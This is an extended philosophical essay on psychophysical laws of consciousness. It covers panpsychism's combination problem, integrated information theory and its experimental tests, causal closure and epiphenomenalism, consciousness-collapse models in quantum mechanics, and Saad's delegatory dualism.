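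Goff has a different solution, although he had argued earlier, in *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness*, that panpsychism could not explain human consciousness. That argument shows only that subjects don't form a larger subject merely by existing, just as car parts don't form an engine until someone connects them properly. Small subjects might form a large one when they stand in a special relation, which Goff calls phenomenal bonding. Nobody can observe this relation, because each of us can introspect only one subject. But physicists describe spatial relations only mathematically, and Goff suggests that bonding might be the inner nature of some relation they already know.

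If so, it is hard to see how bonding could produce human beings. Chalmers points out that particles everywhere stand in spatial relations to one another. If A is bonded to C whenever both are bonded to B, the whole universe may be one giant subject. If not, there will be a separate small subject for every bonded pair. To get one subject per person, bonding has to stop at roughly the edge of a brain, and no basic physical relation stops there. Goff doesn't claim to understand the relation. He thinks of it as whatever relation makes subjects produce a further subject, which doesn't explain how they produce it.

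He also explains why common sense can't supply the rule. Most people would say that particles form a subject when they form an animal or an animal's brain. But there is no precise moment when sperm and egg become an organism, just as there is no precise height at which a man becomes tall. "Tall" is vague because speakers could make it exact in many ways and haven't chosen one. Goff finds it hard to see how "conscious" could be vague in that way. If it isn't, a basic rule about when subjects arise would need an exact boundary, which biology does not provide.

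Pautz doubts that Russellian monists are any better off than dualists even if they find a rule. Most Russellian monists believe there are principles of combination that someone who knew the inner nature of matter could recognise as true by reasoning alone. Dualists can accept the same principles but hold that they are laws of nature, which might have been different. The philosopher Luke Roelofs answered that principles of reason are so unlike laws of nature that they don't make a theory more complicated. Pautz rejects this because, as he argued about grounding, two theories with the same basic principles are equally complex. He accepts that panpsychists would settle the matter, and have an argument against dualism, if they could derive the known facts about brains and experiences from a few obviously true principles. Nobody can do this, so he recommends staying neutral about whether the principles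 are truths of reason or laws of nature.

His comparison does not apply to a monist who says that a human experience is nothing but a complicated arrangement of small experiences, as a yellow face is nothing but an arrangement of yellow pixels. This version of monism would need no further principle, but it faces the full combination problem, and Pautz thinks it has even worse problems than ordinary physicalism.

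### Replies to the combination problem

Some panpsychists try to remove the subjects. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, the philosopher Sam Coleman suggests that the world consists of qualities like the redness people experience, but without anyone experiencing them, so there are no small subjects to combine. He still has to explain how a person becomes aware of a quality, and according to Chalmers he explains this by the function awareness performs. Chalmers objects that one can conceive of any such function without awareness, so the original gap between function and experience reappears.

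Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that all theorists of consciousness have problems of this sort. A person who sees a piano while hearing it has one experience that includes both, and nobody has a good account of this unity. She takes this to suggest that we don't know some important facts about how experiences combine. She is probably right about that, but the problem isn't equally serious for everyone. A dualist can suppose that a law links the state of the whole brain directly to the whole experience, without building it from smaller ones. Only a panpsychist who rejects basic laws of combination is committed to building it that way.

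Goff's latest view, hybrid cosmopsychism, accepts part of the difficulty. It holds that subjects of experience are strongly emergent, which in his terminology normally means that basic laws bring them into existence, but that what these subjects experience is not. If this works, the law can specify less than Broad's laws did. It need not pair each brain state with a quality, though it must still specify when a new subject appears.

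### From experience to a formula

Tononi's theory gives an exact answer to that question. In 1998, he and Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain activity behind consciousness must share two features of experience. Every experience is a single whole, and it is one of an enormous number of possible experiences. The first version of integrated information theory appeared in 2004. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe it as addressing the hard problem backwards, because it starts from consciousness and then specifies what a physical system must be like to have it.

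*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022; journal version 2023) sets out the current version of the theory. It starts with "axioms" about every experience and turns each into a "postulate" about the conscious physical system. The postulates concern the system's cause-effect power, meaning its ability to affect things and be affected.

| | Axiom about experience | Postulate about the system |
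|---|---|---|
| Existence | It exists | It has cause-effect power |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | It has this power over itself |
| Information | It is this specific one | Its state selects specific causes and effects |
| Integration | It is one whole | Dividing it destroys some of this power |
| Exclusion | It contains this much, no more and no less | It has definite borders |
| Composition | It has parts and relations | Its parts have causes and effects that overlap |

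Some of the axioms are hard to deny. Exclusion is less secure, and Barrett and colleagues call it a reasonable assumption that isn't obvious from introspection. The postulates are much more open to question because they don't follow logically from the axioms. Someone can be certain that her experience is a single whole and still wonder why a conscious brain has to be a single whole in its causes and effects, and which formula would measure this.

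A simplified calculation shows what integration means. Take two units, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). At every step, A copies B and B copies A:

| Now (A, B) | Next (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that all four present states are equally likely. If you know the pair's present state, you know which of four next states will follow, which is 2 bits of information. A's next state depends entirely on B, so A's present state alone gives 0 bits about A's next state. The same is true of B, whose next state depends entirely on A. The pair therefore carries 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits that its parts do not.

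If each unit copies itself instead, the pair's present state still fixes its next state, which again gives 2 bits. But each unit's present state now also fixes its own next state, which gives 1 bit for A and 1 bit for B. The difference is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, so on this measure the units are two separate things.

Version 4.0 uses a different measure of information, considers the past as well as the future of the system's actual state, and compares the whole system with every way of dividing it. The result is the system integrated information, φ<sub>s</sub>. According to the theory, a piece of matter is conscious only if its φ<sub>s</sub> is higher than that of every other piece that overlaps with it. The theory then describes how all the parts of this system constrain one another. This structure of constraints is supposed to determine what the experience is like. The better-known quantity Φ is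 the sum of the integrated information in the structure, and it is supposed to give the amount of consciousness.

The rule about overlaps solves a problem that Seager raised. If someone's brain lost 100,000 scattered neurons, the rest would still be conscious. The intact brain already contains that remainder and countless others like it, but nobody thinks a person contains countless minds. On Tononi's theory, only the system with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> among those that overlap is conscious. The theory also resolves an ambiguity in Chalmers's double-aspect principle, under which the information in a switch depended on which of its effects one considered. Tononi's theory considers only a system's effects on itself.

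But Chalmers points out that, under this rule, two physically identical systems could differ in consciousness because one of them is part of a more integrated system. A person whose brain became part of such a system would lose her own consciousness, even if nothing inside her brain had changed. This is odd for a theory that starts from the premise that experience exists for itself.

Panpsychists lack a rule that identifies exactly one subject in each region. Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, argues that Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) would help with the combination problem if panpsychists could adopt it, but that IIT and Russellian panpsychism are incompatible as they stand. She calls the obstacle the coarse-graining problem. IIT selects the scale of description with the highest value of integrated information, which might be the scale of neurons,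 whereas Russellian panpsychists usually start from particles.

### Law or identity

Barrett and colleagues distinguish two forms of integrated information theory. In the weak form, researchers look for measurable features of the brain that accompany consciousness and help explain it in particular experimental situations. The strong form identifies every experience, anywhere in the universe, with the quantities in the formula.

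Tononi's central claim is therefore an identity, so the system does not produce experience. Chalmers notes that one could also treat the claim as a fundamental law, under which systems with a certain structure produce experiences as something additional. The formula would be the same, but as a law it would be a specific version of E = f(P), and the view would be closer to dualism.

Tononi and his colleagues might object that both descriptions start in the wrong place, because they hold that only experience is immediately given and that physical existence is an explanatory construct. Still, someone who knew everything about the causes and effects in a system could not deduce that the system feels anything without the theory's central principle. That principle mentions consciousness, and on either description it is basic to the explanation, like the identities that physicalists cannot derive.

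Integrated information theory would at least be a single principle. It is hard to apply because the number of ways to divide a system grows so fast with the system's size. There are 511 ways to divide ten units into two groups, and about 10<sup>90</sup> ways to divide 300. This is no objection to a basic law, which can be short even if nobody can calculate its consequences, as with quantum mechanics for most large molecules.

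A more serious objection, from Barrett and colleagues, is that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems. The formula needs separate components that change in separate steps, while the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields. They add that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Researchers have computed other quantities that they hope behave like Φ, but these are not approximations to it. So the theory does not yet offer a law that could be added to those of physics, although a version for fields might.

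The theory has had some success in explaining the structure of experience. In a flat grid of units, each connected to its neighbours, any connected patch is integrated, because dividing it would cut some connections. These patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions that people can distinguish in their field of vision. Tononi and Andrew Haun proposed in 2019 that this is why vision seems spread out in space. Similarly, a chain of units connected in one direction matches the feeling that time flows. Barrett and colleagues say that no other major theory explains such features. But touch is spread out as well, so the grid alone does not explain why an experience is visual. Researchers are still trying to explain colours in this way.

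### The conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered a counterexample that he thought refuted integrated information theory. He considered large networks of XOR gates, simple components that switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on. Some of these networks are so densely connected that any way of dividing them cuts many links, and their Φ can grow without limit as the number of gates increases. Aaronson concluded that, if the theory were true, a device that only applies a simple error-correcting code could be far more conscious than a human being.

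Tononi accepted the calculation and the conclusion. He added that Aaronson hadn't needed such an elaborate network, since a large enough two-dimensional grid of gates would do. He thought we should not trust our intuition that a grid can't be conscious. He asked Aaronson to imagine staring at a blank wall. Someone who does this isn't solving a problem or thinking about much, but she still has a rich experience of space, and parts of the visual cortex are organised like a grid.

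Aaronson answered that people understand the word "conscious" through clear cases, and that a theory that gets those cases wrong is no longer about consciousness. This seems too strict, because a well-supported theory could reasonably correct people's opinions about whether grids are conscious, since nobody has experienced being one. But Tononi's theory would need very strong support from the cases people can check. The blank wall example provides little support because it shows that a person can have an experience without doing much, which leaves open whether a grid can have one on its own.

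### What experiments can show

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from experiments that stimulate the brain through the skull with magnetic pulses and record the electrical response. When people are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local and is much more uniform. An index of this complexity helps doctors assess brain-injured patients who cannot communicate. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have developed the index without some version of the theory, but they note that the results fit the weak version equally well, and arguably fit rival theories too.

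One rival is global workspace theory, according to which people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain makes it available to many other brain systems. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, an international group, published a test of both theories in *Nature*. Advocates of each theory had agreed in advance on what it predicted. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography or electrodes inside the skull.

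Tononi's side predicted that areas at the back of the brain would carry information about a picture, and would stay active and synchronised with each other for as long as it was visible. The researchers found the information and the lasting activity, but not the lasting synchronisation. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was generally missing, and the front of the brain carried little information about some details that people could see, such as which way a face was turned.

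Both theories therefore failed a prediction that their own supporters had approved. But nobody derived Tononi's predictions by calculating Φ for a brain. They depend on the further assumption that the back of the brain is the most integrated part because of how it is connected. A defender can give up that assumption, or the supposed link with synchrony, and keep the formula. If every prediction had succeeded, the experiment would have supported a claim about where human consciousness is located but left open whether grids are conscious.

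Some researchers think this disqualifies the theory. In 2023, 124 of them signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, and in 2025 about a hundred defended the charge in *Nature Neuroscience*, arguing mainly that its core claims are untestable. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the critics were assuming a rival view, that consciousness is determined by what the brain computes. In a third article, the neuroscientists Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth rejected the accusations on both sides.

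The critics are right that no experiment has tested the identity itself. But any general claim about which systems are conscious, including the claim that only systems with certain functions are, will go beyond the evidence from people who can report their experiences. Scientists accept general laws that they have tested in only a few cases, if the laws are simple and fit the results. The fair complaint against Tononi's theory is that Φ is not well defined, so nobody can yet say exactly what the theory predicts, even for people who can report their experiences.

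The theory also has a limit that better mathematics would not remove. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that, for any network with loops, a longer one without loops can respond to inputs in the same way over a given period. For example, if the two units that copy each other start with A on and B off, they swap states at every step. A row of separate pairs, in which each A copies the previous pair's B and each B copies the previous pair's A, gives the same sequence. But no unit in the row affects anything that affects it in return, so under version 4.0 the row has no integrated information. A brain rebuilt on this plan would say "I'm in pain" whenever the original would, though the theory implies that it would feel nothing.

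No test based on what subjects say or do could reveal which of the two was conscious. Only a theory in which integration itself affects matter, such as a model where high Φ triggers quantum collapse, would predict a physical difference that experimenters could look for. Without such a theory, researchers have to assume that normal human reports are accurate, find the formula that best fits them, and rely on its simplicity to justify applying it to anything else. Chalmers expected to find psychophysical laws this way. But an identity theorist could use the same formula, and the experiments would not show that it was a law.

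## Whether consciousness could act on matter if physics is closed

If integrated information theory is a psychophysical law, it adds experiences to a brain without changing what the brain does. This conflicts with the belief, which nearly everyone holds, that experiences affect behavior. On this view, a man with toothache calls the dentist and says that his tooth hurts because he feels pain. If his pain moves his hand and his lips, experience acts on matter.

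Philosophers have turned this belief into an argument against dualism. E. J. Lowe's *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (2000) examines arguments that run roughly as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Some experiences cause physical events.
3. These events do not, in general, have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So those experiences are physical.

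Premise 3 allows for rare coincidences, such as two bullets hitting a prisoner at the same moment when either alone would have killed him. But it would be odd if every wince had two sufficient causes, a brain state and a separate pain.

Most dualists therefore give up premise 1 or premise 2. If they keep closure, experience has no physical effects, and scientists could explain everything people say about it without mentioning it. If they say that experience acts on matter, physics as we know it is incomplete. Ole Koksvik's thesis *In Defence of Interactionism* (2006) argues that dualists should say that experience acts, partly because the alternative conflicts with firmly held intuitions. It opens by quoting Lewis, who rejected this kind of dualism but called it "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation".

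### Explaining why people say they are conscious

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers describes a consequence of physics being closed that he calls "the paradox of phenomenal judgment". A phenomenal judgment is a judgment about one's own experience, for instance that a pain is getting worse. People express such judgments by moving their lips and fingers, and if physics is closed, these movements have a complete physical explanation. But Chalmers holds that no physical account implies that anyone has experiences, so the explanation of why he wrote a book about consciousness need not mention consciousness. In a zombie world, which is physically identical to ours but lacks consciousness, his twin writes the same book for the same physical reasons, but the twin's claims to have experiences are false.

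Chalmers replies that explaining a belief is different from justifying it. Someone who believes there is a table in front of her needs a causal link to the table, because the table is separate from her and she might be mistaken about it. He thinks she is directly acquainted with her own experience, without any such separation, and that having the experience justifies her belief about it. Her zombie twin has the same brain states but has no experience, so it lacks that evidence. Chalmers later added that some beliefs about an experience contain the experience itself, so the twin would not share those beliefs.

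This may explain how she can know that she is in pain, but not why she says so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, pressed this objection in 2008. On the epiphenomenalist's view, the same chain of causes, from brain to nerves to muscles, produces both Chalmers's typing and the zombie's. A self-contained system in Chalmers's head therefore produces his sentences about experience, and would produce them even if he had no experiences. Yudkowsky thought it would be a miracle if those sentences happened to be true. He also couldn't see why anyone would add a nonphysical property to the world and then deny that it has any effects.

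Chalmers answered that Yudkowsky had refuted the wrong thesis. Interactionists and Russellian monists also think zombies are possible, and he did not favour epiphenomenalism over their views. This is a fair defence of the zombie argument, but epiphenomenalists still have to deal with the miracle.

She might compare a judgement about pain with a barometer. A falling barometer is a good guide to a coming storm because low air pressure causes both, even though the storm doesn't make the barometer fall. In the same way, a brain state might cause both a pain and the belief that one is in pain. If a psychophysical law connects the brain state with the pain, it is no accident that the belief is true. I think this is her best reply, but the comparison is imperfect. People learned to trust barometers by checking them against the weather that followed. Nobody can check a belief about pain against the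 pain except by forming another belief about it, and that belief would also have purely physical causes.

### Whether data could favour one law over another

Closure also makes psychophysical laws hard to test, as Johannes Kleiner, who works on mathematical models of consciousness, and the philosopher Stephan Hartmann argued in 2021. Experimenters record their results physically, as button presses, brain scans and computer files. If physics is closed, the laws of physics and the earlier physical state of the laboratory determine those records, or at least the probability of each result. Two theories that agree about physics and disagree only about which states are conscious must therefore make the same predictions about the records.

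Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the consequence plain. Let L₁ and L₂ be two psychophysical laws and D the recorded data. Then

P(L₁ | D) / P(L₂ | D) = [P(D | L₁) / P(D | L₂)] × [P(L₁) / P(L₂)].

Both laws make the data equally probable, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the experiment doesn't change the odds. Suppose injured people feel pain every day under L₁ and every day except Tuesday under L₂, but complain equally loudly on Tuesdays under both laws. A scientist can still prefer L₁ because it is simpler, but she would have preferred it before running the experiment.

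Physicalists face a version of this problem, as Levine's example of C-fibres and hydraulic valves showed. But they can at least say that people report pain because they are in pain, since they think the pain is one of the physical causes of the report.

In practice, researchers assume that people's reports are mostly true. If so, the data favour L₁, because under L₂ everyone who complains on a Tuesday is mistaken. But the assumption is itself a claim about how physical events correspond to experiences, and recordings cannot support it, for the reason Kleiner and Hartmann give.

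First-person evidence escapes the argument in principle, because the argument concerns only recorded data. A woman who burns her hand and feels pain has unrecorded evidence against L₂. Her pain is certain under L₁ and impossible under L₂, so the fraction in Bayes's theorem is no longer 1. Feigl's imaginary autocerebroscope would let her collect such evidence about her own brain.

Her first-person evidence would not help her much, though. If her memories are stored in her brain, they are recordings too, and she would seem to remember last Tuesday's pain whether or not she had felt it. She also cannot combine her evidence with other people's. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable way to tell whether two people in an experiment share it, and argues that all private or inexpressible aspects are non-collatable.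 Finally, if her brain draws the conclusion from her pain, she will reject L₂ whether or not it is true. First-person evidence therefore helps only if Chalmers is right that acquaintance with an experience can justify a belief even when the experience did nothing to produce it. Someone who finds that hard to accept has a good reason to hope that experience acts on the brain.

### Whether known physics leaves any room

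Carroll argues that this hope requires changing the best-tested part of physics. He bases this on the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The Core Theory leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, so it is not a final theory. But Carroll thinks that physicists know where it applies and that brains are well inside that domain.

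The reason is that the Core Theory is an effective field theory, which is meant to hold as long as particles exchange less than a certain amount of energy, whatever deeper theory lies beneath it. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory for exchanges of up to about 10<sup>11</sup> electron volts. Chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10<sup>2</sup>. For the theory to fail there, physicists would have to have misjudged its range by a factor of more than a billion. If an undiscovered force were strong enough to affect a neuron, colliders would already have produced its particle, because in a quantum field theory a particle that can push an electron can also appear when electrons collide.

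Carroll argues that the laws do not behave differently in very complicated systems, because in the Core Theory each field responds only to the fields at the same point. An electron obeys the same equation in a brain as in a rock, since nothing at its location distinguishes the two. A brain is also sparse by the standards of particle physics. A natural unit of volume for an electron is a cube about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> centimetres across, and a brain has room for about 10<sup>32</sup> of these but contains only about 10<sup>27</sup> particles.

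He also considers giving particles mental states of their own. Suppose every electron could be either happy or sad. Physicists calculate how often a reaction occurs by adding up all the ways it can occur, and there would now be more ways. If happy and sad electrons were otherwise alike, collisions of light would produce pairs of electrons and positrons about twice as often as they do, which experiments rule out. If all electrons are equally happy, there is no conflict with experiment, but their happiness has no effect on anything.

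This is a strong argument against forces of the familiar kind. It is weaker against someone who rejects the framework, as Carroll acknowledges. He grants that particle physicists' results do not strictly rule out a law that takes effect only in complex systems, because they usually study a few particles at a time. But he argues that such a law would overthrow the principle of locality, and that nobody has a reason from physics to expect it. *A dualist theory of experience* (Saad 2025) describes a view on which experiences cause small deviations in the firing of neurons, which ordinary causes then amplify into behaviour. Saad thinks nobody can yet check for these deviations. That is true, but nobody can yet check for many other small deviations that nobody believes in either.

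Carroll also points out that if a mental state changed a particle's mass or charge, energy would apparently not be conserved. The philosopher of physics Brian Pitts has a good answer to such objections. Energy is conserved because the laws are the same at all times. If minds sometimes intervened, the laws would not be uniform where they did, so we should not expect energy to be conserved there. Interactionists will therefore deny that energy is conserved in brains, and their opponents need evidence from brains to show that it is.

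Quantum measurement is the remaining place to look for an effect of consciousness on matter. The deterministic equation Carroll relies on covers systems nobody is measuring, and physicists disagree about what happens when somebody measures them.

### The observer in quantum theory

An electron can be in a superposition, written a|left⟩ + b|right⟩, in which it has no definite position. The Schrödinger equation describes how this state changes smoothly over time. But anyone who measures the position finds the electron on the left, with probability |a|², or on the right, with probability |b|². In the textbook account, the measurement makes the state collapse to either |left⟩ or |right⟩.

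The account does not specify what counts as a measurement. If a detector obeys the Schrödinger equation too, it should become superposed along with the electron:

a|left⟩|detector shows left⟩ + b|right⟩|detector shows right⟩.

The same applies to the eye and then the brain of whoever reads the detector. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1932 that physicists can draw the line between the observed system and the observer almost anywhere along this chain. Later writers credit him with the idea that consciousness causes the collapse, but Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, find him neutral on that point. The physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer said more clearly in 1939 that the observer's consciousness is essential.

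In 1961, Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who watches for a flash of light. If the friend obeys the Schrödinger equation, she is in a superposition of having seen the flash and not having seen it until Wigner asks her. Wigner found this absurd because it implied that she was "in a state of suspended animation" until she answered. He concluded that the equations of quantum mechanics must be different for conscious beings, though he later gave up this view.

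Under Wigner's proposal, experience would affect matter, because a basic law would include it as an input. The philosopher of physics David Albert objected that such a law makes no definite predictions until someone specifies exactly which things are conscious. Quantum mechanics also does not require the proposal. The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse, and in other theories collapse happens spontaneously, with no role for observers. The puzzle about measurement therefore leaves a gap that consciousness could fill, but it is not independent evidence that consciousness acts on matter.

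### Minds in a world without collapse

Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer proposed a different role for consciousness in 1988. On their view, the wave function never collapses. When Wigner's friend looks, her brain enters a superposition of a brain that saw the flash and a brain that did not, but minds never enter superpositions. If the squared amplitude for the flash is 0.7, a mind attached to her brain has a 70% chance of seeing the flash.

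If each person had only one mind, it would follow one branch and leave her body mindless in the others. Someone talking to a friend might then be talking to a mindless body. Albert and Loewer therefore gave each brain infinitely many minds, which divide in the right proportions at every branching, so that the person's body has minds in every branch.

In Albert and Loewer's theory, the physical world is deterministic, but a basic law about minds involves chance. Two minds attached to the same brain can go on to have different experiences, so the physical facts fix only the proportion of minds that have each experience. Minds still do not affect matter. The friends in both branches say what they saw because of what happens in their brains, so the theory still faces the paradox of phenomenal judgment.

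The physicist Don Page does without lasting minds. The basic mental items in his theory are conscious perceptions, each of which is everything that someone is aware of at one moment. Every possible perception p has an "awareness operator" A(p), a mathematical object that picks out the relevant aspect of the quantum state ψ, and the amount of that perception in the world is

m(p) = ⟨ψ|A(p)|ψ⟩.

In the simplest case, A(p) picks out a single brain state, and m(p) is the squared amplitude of that state. The formula is an exact quantum version of E = f(P). But Page doesn't specify the operators. A list of them would be the general rule from brain states to experiences that Bourget and Pautz doubt anyone will find.

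Page uses first-person evidence by noting that the share of m(p) in the total can serve as the probability of having perception p. A theory then scores better if it makes one's own present perception more likely, so different psychophysical laws get different scores even when they predict the same recordings. This method works only for someone who accepts that her perception is evidence in addition to what her brain has registered.

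Page said that there must be a theory of consciousness because he could imagine a universe with our physics in which human beings were automatons. Henson (2012) questions this reasoning in *Consciousness in Physics*, where he wonders why the automaton Page in that universe is also expounding theories of consciousness.

### A law on which experience collapses the wave function

Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have tried to make Wigner's idea precise enough to test, though they do not endorse it. They point out that physicists tend to reject it because it leads to dualism, while philosophers reject dualism because it conflicts with physics. If collapse is a gap in physics, these objections do not count against a view that combines dualism with Wigner's idea.

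They start from the idea that experience, or its physical correlate, resists superposition. A detector can be in two states at once, but when the superposition reaches the part of the brain that corresponds to experience, everything connected with it collapses. The simplest version of the law is that experience can never be in a superposition, even for an instant, but under that law no one could ever wake up.

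The cause is the quantum Zeno effect, named after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. Take a system that starts out asleep and would, if left alone, pass smoothly to being awake over a time T. On the way it has to pass through superpositions of the two. Suppose its probability of being found awake after a time t is sin²(πt/2T). This is 0 at the start and 1 at time T. Now suppose that something forces the system to be definitely asleep or definitely awake N times during this period, at equal intervals. Each time, it has only just begun to change, so it nearly always returns to being asleep and has to start again. The probability that it is asleep every time is cos²(π/2N) multiplied by itself N times:

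| Number of collapses | Probability of never having woken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

If experience can never be superposed, collapse is continuous, and a universe that began without consciousness would have a 100% probability of staying that way. Chalmers and McQueen (2022), in *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen*, argue that this problem affects nearly every theory on which measurement causes collapse, whether or not the theory mentions consciousness.

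They therefore weaken the law so that experience can enter superpositions but tends to leave them. For this they borrow an equation from the physicist Philip Pearle and others:

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − ½λ(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ.

The term with H, the energy, is the ordinary Schrödinger equation. A is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average in the present state, dW is a random jolt, and λ sets the speed of collapse. When A has a definite value, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero, and only the ordinary equation remains. Otherwise the state changes randomly until A has one definite value.

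Pearle compares this to two gamblers with $60 and $40 who bet a dollar on each coin toss until one of them has all the money. Since the game is fair, the first gambler's expected holding stays at $60. At the end he has either $100 or nothing, so he must have a 60% chance of winning. In the same way, each alternative wins with a probability equal to its initial squared amplitude, as quantum mechanics requires.

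Chalmers and McQueen take A to be the structure that integrated information theory assigns to a system. They don't use Φ, the system's overall amount of consciousness, because seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one might have the same Φ, and then a superposition of the two would not collapse. The physicist Adrian Kent replies in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* that equal Φ would require an exact symmetry between the brain states for green and blue, which real brains are very unlikely to have.

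A quantum computer could test the model. Integrated information theory attributes a little consciousness even to a pair of units that keep copying each other. Experimenters could try to put such a pair into a superposition of two states with different structures, then recombine the alternatives and look for interference. Suppose each alternative has an amplitude of ½ for setting off a detector. If the superposition has survived, the amplitudes add, and the probability of detection is (½ + ½)² = 1. If the pair has collapsed, the probabilities add instead, giving ¼ + ¼ = ½, a difference that would show up over enough repetitions.

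In 2016 researchers built a quantum gate that swaps two bits and leaves them alone at the same time. The gate does not test the theory, because the two bits do not influence each other in both directions and so the theory does not count them as conscious. Chalmers and McQueen expect that a suitable device will show interference, and think it would be foolhardy to bet against this. If it does, the combination of standard integrated information theory with rapid collapse is false. They could adopt slower collapse, but then people might spend long periods in superpositions of different experiences. They could also require a minimum amount of Φ, which experimenters could test only with larger devices. By 2019 experimenters had observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, far fewer than a brain contains.

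Even if the model passed every test, it would give experience a rather strange role. The man with toothache wants his pain to make him ring the dentist. In the model, his experience helps put his brain into one definite state, but chance determines which state, and ordinary neural processes produce whatever follows.

### Kent's argument and a difficulty for any such law

Kent (2016) has a more general reason to expect new physics. *Quanta and Qualia* follows William James in arguing that if experience had no effects, we could not explain its usefulness for survival, including the fit between pain and harm. Kent also thinks a law for consciousness would have to specify which of the brain's information is experienced. A brain's neurons send about 10<sup>13</sup> signals a second, while simple word-recognition tasks suggest that people process about 100 bits a second, not all of it consciously.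 Nothing in known physics picks out the small part that people experience.

He sketches a law under which experience shifts quantum probabilities:

P<sub>true</sub>(D) = C × P<sub>q</sub>(D) × A(D).

D is a possible distribution of experiences over the whole history of the universe, P<sub>q</sub> is its ordinary quantum probability, A(D) is a weight that depends only on the experiences, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there were two histories with equal quantum probabilities, and the one richer in experience had a weight of 1.02 while the other had 1.01, their probabilities would become about 50.25% and 49.75%. Over a long evolution, such a bias might favour creatures with more experience. Kent calls the model a cartoon and admits that it would work just as well if pain and pleasure were swapped.

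In 2016 Kent thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that something to do with consciousness causes departures from quantum theory, and a 3% chance that anyone would detect them within fifty years. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he puts the chance of new laws of change connected with consciousness at 20%. He accepts that any such effect must be very subtle, because physics already describes living things so well. The figures are personal judgements, but they are enough to justify his proposal to test quantum theory on living organisms and, eventually, on people.

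Henson objects that a positive result would not show that consciousness acts. Physicists would have found a new physical phenomenon in the brain, and they would still need a principle to connect it with experience. Carroll makes a similar point about any mental state that depends wholly on the physical state. Suppose that experience depends on the brain and also affects what the brain does next:

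E = f(P), and P<sub>next</sub> = g(P, E).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives P<sub>next</sub> = g(P, f(P)), which has no term for experience. Chalmers and McQueen accept the corresponding point about their own model. A materialist could adopt the model by saying that the physical structure triggers the collapse and that experience is that structure.

Substituting f(P) for E shows that no measurement of matter could prove that a law has to mention experience, but such a law could still be useful. If f is complicated and g is simple, physicists might understand the brain's behaviour much better by writing E than by writing out f(P) each time. They would still need f to specify when E occurs, so the laws would be about as long in total. The interactionist must then say that the pain causes the wince even though the physical state and the laws already guarantee the wince.

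### Saad's delegation law

Saad takes this position. He distinguishes a state that guarantees an effect, given the laws of nature, from a state that causes it. Physicists are good at finding which states guarantee which effects, but Saad thinks they are less well placed to say which states cause them. He points out that people who agree on the laws still argue about whether there is any causation in fundamental physics.

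Sometimes one thing causes an effect that something else would otherwise have caused. If a major and a sergeant both order the troops to advance, the troops are obeying the major, although the sergeant's order would have been enough. Saad proposes that experiences similarly cause effects that brain states would otherwise have caused. His theory, delegatory dualism, has two fundamental psychophysical laws. In his simplified example, pain is by nature disposed to cause wincing. Under one law, anyone in a physical state disposed to cause wincing is also in pain. Under the other, the pain causes the wince instead of the physical state.

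The theory avoids double causes, because the experience causes the wince in place of the physical state. It also predicts that functional duplicates have the same experiences, as Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance requires. On this theory closure is strictly false, since the wince has a nonphysical cause. But the wince is exactly what the physical state would have produced, so no experiment in physics or neuroscience could reveal the violation, and Carroll's evidence does not count against the theory.

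Saad expects the objection that this looks rigged, because brains with experiences and objects without them would obey different laws and yet appear to obey the same one. He replies that the difference stays hidden because experiences arise only where their dispositions match those of the physical state, and not because he adjusted anything to hide it. This answers the objection, but a law that no experiment could detect needs some other kind of support. The laws are also longer than they look, because they refer to what each experience is disposed to do. Saad leaves open which dispositions belong to which experiences, and a complete list might be as long as the one that troubled Adams.

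The theory improves on epiphenomenalism in one way. It allows the pain to cause the man with toothache to say that his tooth hurts. Without the pain, the physical state would itself have caused him to say the same thing, so Yudkowsky could still object that his words are not sensitive to the pain. But a belief can amount to knowledge even if the person would still have held it had it been false. A visitor looking at a Vermeer in a gallery can know that it is there, even if the staff would have hung a perfect copy had the original been on loan. Whether the man's case is similar enough depends on whether the delegation is real, and the only evidence for that is his conviction that his pain made him speak.

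## Whether such laws fit a naturalist picture of the world

Chalmers calls his dualism naturalistic, although it implies that not everything is physical. Philosophers use "naturalism" for at least three claims: that everything is physical, that everything happens according to laws of nature, and that science is the way to find out what there is. A basic psychophysical law conflicts with the first claim, because experience would then be something over and above the physical facts. It fits the second, because it would hold without exception, like any other basic law.

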